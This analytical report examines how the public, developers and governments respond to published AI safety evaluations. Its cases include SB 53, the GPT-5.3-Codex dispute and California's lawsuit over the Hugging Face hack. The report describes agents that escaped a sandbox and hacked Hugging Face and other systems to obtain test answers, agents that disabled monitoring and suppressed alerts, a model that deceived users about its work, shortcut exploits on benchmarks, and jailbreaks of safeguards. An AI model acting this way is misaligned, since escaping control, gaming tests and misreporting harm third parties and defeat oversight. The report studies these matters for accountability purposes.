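Customers could punish a developer faster than anyone else, because cancelling a chatbot subscription takes a minute. But there is no well-known case of their doing so over a published safety result. Some may have done it quietly, since a bank that reads a system card and picks another supplier has no reason to announce it.

Distrust does not necessarily stop people from buying. A Gallup survey with Bentley University found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Other Gallup research found that young adults had become more negative about AI even as they adopted it. In September 2026 some chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, but over the companies' support for caution rather than a lack of it. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies'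 leaders had made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI down.

Unlike a poor restaurant hygiene grade, a worrying AI test result can attract customers, because a model that scores alarmingly high on a hacking test is useful to security teams. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos in April 2026 because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, it gave access to a vetted group of partners who wanted that skill for defence.

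A fall in a company's share price just after it published a bad result would suggest that investors objected. Such a reaction is hard to detect because developers publish the card at about the same time as the model. If a model beats its rivals but does badly on a safety test, the shares may well rise, and nobody can tell how much more they would have risen with a better safety result. The share price of Google's parent company is even less informative, because one model is a small part of its business.

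Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, about eighteen months after the headlines about blackmail, so the test result had clearly not scared investors off altogether. In its registration statement, which the nonprofits quote in their complaint, the company warned of something far worse, a catastrophic AI incident that might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Investors who buy shares after reading that warning are unlikely to sell them because of one bad test result.

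### How often a published result set off the reaction

At least two public reactions began with published results or related documents. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, used OpenAI's own documents to allege that the company had broken California law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The blackmail study also drew complaints on national television, although David Sacks aimed his at the researchers rather than the model. His response suggests that a company that publishes an alarming result risks being blamed for how it ran the test.

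None of the larger protests began with a bad test result. People can object to an incident because it has a victim, or to a missing report because the developer broke a promise, without further argument. A bad test result usually involves no victim, and the developer has normally published it with an explanation of why the safeguards are good enough. Anyone who wants to protest has to dispute that explanation first.

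*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* counted 75 public system cards. One organised complaint would be a rate of about 1%, and ten would be about 13%, both far below the invented 40% in the example of the chain. The comparison is not quite fair, because many of the cards contain nothing alarming, and the 40% applied only to worrying findings that the audience had already understood. Specialists who understand such findings routinely criticise a new card within days. The true rate depends largely on whether a critical newsletter counts as a public reaction. If it does, 40% may be about right for the most closely watched developers. If the reaction has to come from voters, customers or a campaign, the rate is probably a few per cent at most.

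## Response by developers: whether findings change models or safeguards

A developer can change a model or its safeguards within days of reading an outside safety report, without waiting for public protest, if its staff agree that the problem is real. If developers did this reliably, the weak public reaction would matter much less. In the Belfer Center study of November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler searched the public record for such changes and found none for most of the serious findings.

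### From 1,120 findings to 25 responses

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, or about two and a half each. Many findings ask nothing of a developer. If a test shows that a model is bad at hacking, for example, there is nothing to repair. So the researchers narrowed the list twice:

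1. They kept 211 findings (18.8%) that were adverse, rested on empirical evidence and concerned an identifiable model or developer. Each also had to describe something that could be a credible safety hazard according to developers' own safety frameworks.
2. Among those 211, they identified 179 that met criteria for significant risk, which they had set in advance.

The hazards come from the developers' own frameworks, so a developer can't easily dismiss these findings as someone else's concern. But choosing hazards this way probably leaves out harms that the frameworks hardly cover, such as bad advice to people in distress.

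For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a "specific and proportionate" response, meaning a particular mitigation that the company publicly documented and attributed to the finding. A promise to keep improving would not count, nor would a new filter that the company announced without mentioning the finding.

No developer response was found for 154 of the 179 findings (86.0%). The other 25 had one.

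The Belfer Center researchers also documented uptake in public policy for 40 of the 211 findings (19.0%). Only one case involved binding action. The 19% and the 14% do not show that governments respond more often than companies, because the percentages have different bases and taking up a finding in a policy document is presumably easier than changing a product.

### Which way the figures may be wrong

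The researchers' conclusion is about public evidence, so a fix that a company never announced counts as no response. The 14% therefore understates how often developers act. To have fixed more than half of the 179 problems, developers would need to have quietly fixed at least 65 (42%) of the 154 that have no public response. That is quite possible. A company may keep quiet because an announcement would help attackers or embarrass it. But a secret fix does little for accountability, even if it makes the model safer, because outsiders can't distinguish it from neglect.

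The attribution rule pushes the figure in the same direction, because a company may announce a fix without saying where the idea came from. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that system cards frequently mention third-party evaluators only in general terms, which makes it hard to match a change to a finding. Timing also affects the figure, since developers had less than four months to respond to a finding from August 2026 before the study came out.

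Other errors make developers look better than they are. A company can credit an outside report for a change it had already planned. It can also announce a fix that doesn't work, and a documented mitigation counts even if no one has tested it.

Deciding whether a response is specific and proportionate takes judgement, so the researchers may have misclassified some. Ten errors in either direction would not change the overall finding. The true rate would be 19.6% if they had wrongly rejected ten responses and 8.4% if they had wrongly accepted ten.

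The study covers only third-party reports, so its largest omission is probably developers' own testing, which makes up most of the evaluations in system cards. Developers do act on internal results. In December 2025, for instance, OpenAI updated the security of its browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, after its own tests uncovered a new class of attacks (eWeek, *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats*, 2025). The study's figures therefore understate how often testing of any kind changes a product.

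It is less clear how contracts between developers and evaluators affect the result. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviews and approves its outside assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that it never makes payment depend on the results. Its standard terms require written approval before publication and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. If a developer used such terms to block findings it did not intend to fix, the published reports would make it look more responsive than it is. Those reports understate developers' responsiveness if evaluators and developers settle many problems privately and never write them up.

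Developers probably act on outside findings considerably more often than 14% of the time, but nobody outside the companies can say how much more.

The 14% also can't be used directly in the chain of probabilities. The study counts developers' responses whether or not anybody objected, but the chain requires the probability that a developer responds after the public has objected.

### Faults that developers fixed

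Some of the best-documented repairs followed tests by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute. In July 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two vulnerabilities CAISI found. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites.

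CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the two flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack on the AI agent itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported this immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Starting in May 2025, the British institute spent several months testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to change how it enforced its rules or to retrain classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. OpenAI says the institute considered the safeguards much stronger by the end. But OpenAI does not say how many of the reports led to a fix, so a response rate can't be calculated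 even for this case.

Anthropic let US CAISI and UK AISI test the classifiers that protect its Claude models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists several weaknesses that the testers found and the company then patched or used to improve detection. One was a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past safeguards on many requests. Anthropic restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of weakness behind it instead of blocking only that method.

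The testers prompted these repairs by telling the companies privately, not by publishing. Both companies published their accounts on 12 September 2025, after much of the work was done. NIST, the American standards agency, then pointed readers to the two accounts and credited CAISI's research with the improvements. Fixes like these can pass the test for attribution, so some of the 25 responses in the Belfer Center study may also have begun with a private report, and the 14% does not measure what publication alone achieves.

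The testers in these cases had far better access than most outside evaluators get. OpenAI gave the British team unreleased safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, internal policies on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for such misuse. It also switched off parts of the system so that the team could test the others in isolation. Anthropic showed testers its classifiers' scores as they worked. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also credits this kind of access. Testers were in contact with OpenAI about weekly and with Anthropic daily during critical phases, so they could explain problems directly to the engineers who would fix them.

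The faults were also relatively easy to fix. CAISI could demonstrate a working attack, and OpenAI could stop it in a day without giving up a release. Any company would also want to keep thieves out of its customers' accounts. But if an evaluator reports that a model deceives its users, the developer may not know the cause, and a fix could take months or make the model less useful. The companies also chose which successes to describe, so these cases show that outside findings can change products but give little evidence of how often they do.

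This channel depends on companies' willingness to allow testing before release. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the British institute's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute can still find problems in a later review, but it could not influence the safeguards before launch.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

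Internal tests at OpenAI led to a more drastic response. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company dropped the release in late September because of concerns researchers had raised during the tests.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive, in that it did not always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI confirmed the decision.

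OpenAI gave up a model that was better than its earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. This was a much larger sacrifice than patching a filter, and OpenAI made it before publishing a system card that anyone could object to. The decision would not count in the Belfer Center study, because no third-party report prompted it. It does not appear in Peixoto's chain either, since the company went directly from the test to the decision.

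Jain's statement ties the decision to test results, but other pressures may have contributed. Zeff described the decision as following a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue, and another incident would have harmed OpenAI more in September than a year earlier. The same events, rather than a published evaluation, had already led developers to change how they train their models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, after a wave of such incidents.

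Outsiders learned why OpenAI cancelled the model, but Jain's explanation doesn't include the rates of deception or the level that would have been acceptable. Without these, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI would apply the same standard to the next model. Zeff called such a cancellation rare for a major developer. Developers may have cancelled other models without saying so, since a company has little reason to announce that it has dropped a model nobody was expecting.

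### What developers want from outside testers

Developers have published views on what makes outside testing useful. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that effective assessments have independent judgement, technical rigour, a clear method and suitable expertise, and that they should produce recommendations a developer can act on. The Forum wants outsiders to review a test's design while the developer can still change it, and to repeat tests whose results are surprising or close to a threshold. It insists that outside assessment can complement a company's internal safety processes but not replace them.

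OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state what claim a test supports. A test might estimate the most a model can do, measure how well a safeguard holds up, or compare models under equal conditions. It also asks evaluators to report the tools and computing budget the model had. In one British test of hacking ability, a tenfold increase in the budget improved performance by up to 59%, and the model was still improving at the highest budget. A score from a small budget would have understated how dangerous the model was.

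OpenAI wants evaluators to check whether a model cheated, had seen the questions before, or deliberately did badly. METR at first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some tasks, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

This advice is sensible, and it gives another reason for caution about the 154 findings without a public response. Some may have come from tests with similar flaws, and a developer could reasonably decide that a flawed test doesn't justify changing a product. The developer should say so, but the playbook doesn't include that recommendation. It details what evaluators should tell their readers but doesn't commit OpenAI to responding to their findings. For example, it describes how British testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's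 safeguards against hacking. OpenAI uses the case to explain good test design but doesn't mention whether it fixed the vulnerability.

### How a duty to answer would work

The Belfer Center researchers compared the organisations that evaluate AI with established oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They concluded that AI needs similar formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up.

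A duty to respond can work without giving investigators the power to issue orders, as it does in American transport safety. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them. When it sends one to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must by law reply in writing within 90 days, and must give reasons for any refusal.

For AI, a similar procedure could run as follows:

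1. The developer gives the evaluator enough access to find a problem and demonstrate it.
2. The evaluator reports the problem privately, which starts a deadline.
3. The developer either names a repair and a completion date or explains why it will not make one.
4. After the repair, the evaluator tests the changed system.
5. The evaluator publishes the finding, the developer's answer and the result of the new test, leaving out details that would help an attacker.
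6. If the developer has not answered, or the repair has failed, the case goes to an authority that can require action.

OpenAI has already done something like the third step voluntarily. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it asked outside experts to review its method for estimating the most harm a malicious user could do with it. OpenAI says the advice changed the method. The company recorded which recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others, so readers can dispute those reasons.

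If every developer had to respond publicly to findings, each of the 154 could be classed as fixed, rejected with reasons, or ignored. Developers could still give poor reasons, but the public would be able to read them.

Verifying a repair is easy for some faults and hard for others. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time. If the flaw were still there, the chance of ten failed attacks in a row would be

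0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

or 0.1%, so ten failures would be strong evidence that the repair had worked. Now suppose that a model deceives its user in 1% of tasks (an invented figure). Even without any repair, ten tasks would pass with no deception about 90% of the time. An evaluator would need 299 clean runs in a row before the chance of such luck fell below 5%.

Repeating a test doesn't help if the developer has trained the model on similar scenarios, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the blackmail test. The evaluator then needs new tests that the developer has not seen. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot audit by AVERI, an institute launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. Researchers at Google DeepMind wrote that Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. Keeping the prompts hidden lets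 the evaluator use them again in the next round.

Some risks may have no good test to repeat after a fix. Cotra argues that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A duty to verify fixes would therefore work best for security flaws and weak safeguards, which developers already seem fairly willing to fix. For deception and loss of control, an evaluator might only be able to report that the developer had responded and that the old test no longer showed the problem.

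The laws and proposals so far cover only parts of this procedure. Developers will have to publish summaries of the compliance audits that Illinois will require from 2028, but a compliance audit is not a response to each adverse finding. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are also discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers and can fine them or bar them from the business. Unless the AI body has comparable powers, developers will be able to ignore its findings as easily as they can ignore an evaluator's report today.

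## Response by governments: investigations, lawsuits and new rules

A government can fine a developer or order it to change how it works, but normally only if the developer has broken a law. Until recently, hardly any American laws dealt with AI safety tests. That may be one reason the Belfer Center researchers identified only one serious finding that had led to binding action. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes published test results legally important in an unusual way.

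### How a safety framework becomes binding

SB 53 does not limit how dangerous a model can be. The developer writes its own safety framework, and the law makes the developer keep to it. An alarming test result therefore breaches nothing by itself. A breach occurs when the framework attaches a duty to that result and the developer does not carry it out. A case could develop like this:

1. A developer's framework promises a particular safeguard for any model that reaches a certain test result.
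2. The system card for a new model reports that result.
3. Somebody compares the card with the framework and finds that the safeguard is missing.
4. The attorney general investigates and sues.
5. A court finds a violation and sets a penalty.

Although anyone can make the comparison in step three, only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. A watchdog group that finds a breach therefore has to persuade that one official to act, and Californians elect the attorney general mostly for reasons unrelated to SB 53.

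The penalty depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. These duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. If a developer thinks the state has a 10% chance of catching it and winning in court (an invented figure), the expected fine, or P × C in Lindstedt and Naurin's terms, is at most $100,000. That is far less than a leading model earns. A court could find several violations, and the publicity might cost the company more than the fine, but the fine alone is unlikely to delay a release.

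SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Developers can change their frameworks if they publish and justify any material change within 30 days, so a company can openly withdraw a promise it no longer wants to keep.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's safety framework. The rating meant OpenAI considered the model good enough at coding that people might do serious damage with it.

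For models with high cyber risk, the framework calls for special safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that this model didn't need them. The disagreement is about when the duty applies:

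- On the Midas Project's reading, a model needs the safeguards if it has high cyber risk.
- On OpenAI's reading, a model needs them only if it has high cyber risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

If GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, it needed the safeguards on both readings. OpenAI therefore has to be right about the wording and also right that the model lacked autonomy, whereas the Midas Project wins if OpenAI is wrong about either. Suppose OpenAI has a 70% chance of being right on each point, and that the two are independent (invented figures again). The chance that it complied is then

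0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

or slightly less than even.

To assess autonomy, OpenAI relied on the judgement of internal experts and on proxy evaluations, which test something related to autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This casts doubt on OpenAI's assessment but does not refute it, since a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of the level OpenAI had in mind.

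OpenAI called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and saw no ambiguity. The Midas Project said that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI has no good answer to this, because it could easily have amended the framework first. Instead, it published the narrower interpretation in the same document that reported the model's high rating. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but a safety framework is not a contract, and a judge might give the developer more latitude.

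The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI transparency, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. An investigation may have begun unannounced, so the official response belongs in the third grade of evidence, "not publicly documented". The earlier steps are unusually well documented. OpenAI published the rule, the test result and its defence, and a watchdog group built its allegation from them without needing a leak or an accident.

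Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. In his summary, a company has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it when necessary. But the low requirements make the law harder to enforce. If the state punishes a company for breaking a precise promise, other companies have a reason to make vaguer ones.

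### The attack on Hugging Face

California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. They had escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from the internet. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, adds that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

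Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. It announced the incident on 21 July.

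The public therefore learned of the danger from the announcement of an attack, before any system card could have described the models involved. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. In early September the public learned that OpenAI's agents had also hacked a German website in May and used it as a message board for each other. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks and "kept it under wraps".

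### Why SB 53 did not cover it

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the Hugging Face attack fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but losing control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the theft of five datasets is far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

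Another part of the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. A lawyer could argue that the agents fitted this description because they escaped during a test of hacking, not deception, but OpenAI's lawyers could dispute almost every part of that argument.

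On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. It was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law, although Hugging Face's chief executive had called on 3 August for compulsory disclosure of such attacks. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor these models for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information.

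This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It might not cover the hack of the German website, if the agents could not access anything confidential there. It would also leave out agents that attack only their developer's own systems, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models bypassing internal security controls.

OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after the governor signed it, and some commentators were suspicious of its change of mind. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider observed that OpenAI could present its unreleased models as frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Calvin also remembered how OpenAI had behaved during the debate over the bill, but he welcomed the request because policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release. The request probably does help, because a legislator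 who proposes the same amendment can now quote a company that it would bind. But it came in the last days of California's legislative session, which left little time to act on it.

### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could act without waiting for an amendment. In September his office announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the office was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law. The office served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 30 September. Bonta sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI announced the attack.

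Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico article, reports that Bonta was among the officials who approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. In return, OpenAI signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. An official who has negotiated such commitments has a personal reason to care whether the company keeps them.

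The cover of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds, neither of which is SB 53. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The four nonprofits had invoked the same law against OpenAI and other developers four days earlier, but unlike them, the attorney general does not have to show that he has lost money or property. The second is public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. A court can order whoever causes a nuisance to abate it, meaning to remove the danger.

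Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He says that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, left off or removed the protections it builds into released models, and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers.

This argument relies on OpenAI's published statements, because a claim of deception has to start from what the company told people. Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. He alleges that these assurances were misleading and that the company did not follow its own internal policies. As in a claim under SB 53, the company would be judged by its own promises. But the Unfair Competition Law can reach a promise in any public statement, while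 SB 53 makes only the safety framework binding.

Bonta also uses OpenAI's safety research against it. According to Boone, Bonta cites an October report in which the company disclosed that agents working inside it could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. He also cites a later research report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. So a law enforcement official did use published safety findings. But the attack came first, and it was the subject of the investigation that led to the lawsuit.

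The investigation produced some of the most damaging information. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, about a third at most. The opening example of Peixoto's chain assumed that developers publish 90% of their worrying findings. The actual figure here is much lower, but it covers one company, comes from that company's opponent in court, and concerns incidents rather than test scores. The public learned the larger number only because the state asked, which shows that an official response can lead to more disclosure. Bonta says that even then OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

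OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out one company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He said OpenAI had been open about the incident, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. The first argument is a poor defence to the specific claims, because other developers' problems do not make OpenAI's assurances accurate. Its openness is a better point, and the lawsuit could discourage other companies from being as open, because prosecutors have less to quote when a developer publishes little about its failures. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of hiding the scale of the problem, so fuller disclosure would have removed one of his complaints.

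The nuisance claim may be harder to prove than the deception claim, because the known damage at Hugging Face was small and much of Bonta's argument is about possible future incidents. He contends that almost any product or service that uses a computer or the internet could be at risk. A judge would have to decide whether such a risk is serious and definite enough to justify controlling how a company does its research.

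### What the lawsuit could cost

Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices he calls unlawful, abate the nuisance, return money or property it obtained improperly, and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

The size of the penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, the total would be

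80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. But if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled, and there were 100,000 (an invented figure), the total would be $500 million. The court orders could matter more than either amount. For instance, a judge who required outside approval of OpenAI's test environments could delay its research for months.

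By Boone's count, at least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over different harms, accusing it of harming children or giving adults dangerous advice through ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General, for example, alleges that OpenAI released a product that encourages self-harm and violence while falsely assuring users that it was safe. In all these suits, including California's, the states compare a company's assurances with what its product did. Florida can point to users who were harmed, while Bonta has to rely more on the danger of future attacks.

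### Australia and the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government heard about it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

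The Australian government was a victim, so it had a reason to object without waiting for voters or campaigners, but it took about three months to learn of the incident. A 15-day reporting rule, like the one in SB 53, would have helped only if it covered incidents without deaths or injuries and required the developer to notify the victim as well as its own regulator.

The prime minister's condemnation and the planned crackdown are not sanctions, but attacks abroad can have legal consequences in the United States. Bonta argues in his lawsuit that the Hugging Face break-in was not an isolated failure. As evidence, he lists systems that OpenAI's agents have accessed or attacked since July or before, including foreign government databases with sensitive health information.

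### The case for gathering evidence first

Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53, even though it missed the year's best-known AI incident. They argue that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in policies that don't work, but that waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence about risks and safety practices, which legislators can use to write better rules. On this view, the law shouldn't be judged by the number of fines, at least in its first year.

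The argument is reasonable. In early 2025, a legislator regulating frontier models would probably have concentrated on released products, because most of the testing and publicity concerned them. But the Hugging Face attack came from experimental models inside a company. A detailed law written in early 2025 might have imposed large costs on developers and still failed to cover the attack. SB 53 also requires the state to revisit the law every year, which gives legislators a regular chance to apply what they learn.

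But the defence works only if the law produces the evidence. The most important evidence of 2026 reached the public through OpenAI's own announcement, Hugging Face's investigation, journalists and Bonta's inquiry under older laws. Ziosi and colleagues accept that there is a gap. They say California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, strengthen its system for evaluating models, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also regard several decisions about the law as open, including how detailed a framework must be. If California had required OpenAI to state exactly which test results trigger which safeguards, the two readings in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex could hardly both have been plausible.

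Some people behind the Carnegie study have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject. One writer now works at Anthropic, a member of the advisory group works at OpenAI, and another writer works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. They disclose these moves, and the moves don't make the argument wrong. But the companies benefit from a law that mostly requires them to provide information, and readers may want to keep that in mind when weighing the defence.

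### The White House accord

At the federal level, the Trump administration has relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026 six companies signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments and no dates: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list. On 3 December the White House published deadlines, which the companies had agreed with its AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

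| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

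The deadlines improve on the accord's original text because they make it easy to see whether a company has done what it said. Critics need only check the date, as with Google's missing safety report. But the deadlines are mostly for starting the work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, and the timetable sets no date for the auditor to finish. The companies also write the minimum standards themselves, and they promise only to aim for the date of the board meeting.

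The pledges are voluntary, so the accord provides no penalty for missing a deadline. A company that openly missed one would probably face only criticism, but if it falsely claimed to have kept a pledge, it might face a lawsuit for deceiving the public, under the kind of law that Bonta is using.

### What Congress could let the government block

Congress did not publicly examine the Hugging Face attack in the first weeks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Lori Trahan each called for hearings, and 20 House members, fewer than 5% of the chamber, signed a letter asking the Speaker to schedule them. In early September, Irwin could find no committee planning a hearing. She blamed the timing more than indifference. The Senate was in recess, the House had one working week left before the midterm elections, and members were also dealing with a budget bill and a war with Iran.

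Published analysis partly prompted Sanders' reaction. After the attack, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and METR's Ajeya Cotra, who had helped to investigate it, each wrote an alarmed account. Cotra thought the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover by AI. Irwin reports that these posts got Sanders' attention, and Sanders called for an immediate pause in advanced AI development. This is a short version of Peixoto's chain, in which experts explained a technical event and a senator reacted. But Cotra and Patel were interpreting an attack, and a table of test scores from the same models seems very unlikely to have had the same effect.

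Sanders and Casar then announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and to pause advanced AI development. Such a law would let the government block a whole category of models before anyone built them. Published evaluations would have little effect on whether the ban applied to today's developers, except perhaps as evidence that a system was close to the banned level.

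Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, a bipartisan group, proposed a narrower power on 19 November in an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and be more transparent. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties for violations and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger rules.

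A published evaluation could matter a great deal here, because officials would need evidence that a particular model was dangerous, but it might seldom be enough. A system card usually reports what a model could do in a test and what safeguards the developer has added. The developer would argue that a danger contained by those safeguards is neither serious nor immediate. Officials would have a much easier case after an attack, because the danger would be obvious, but by then the damage would have begun.

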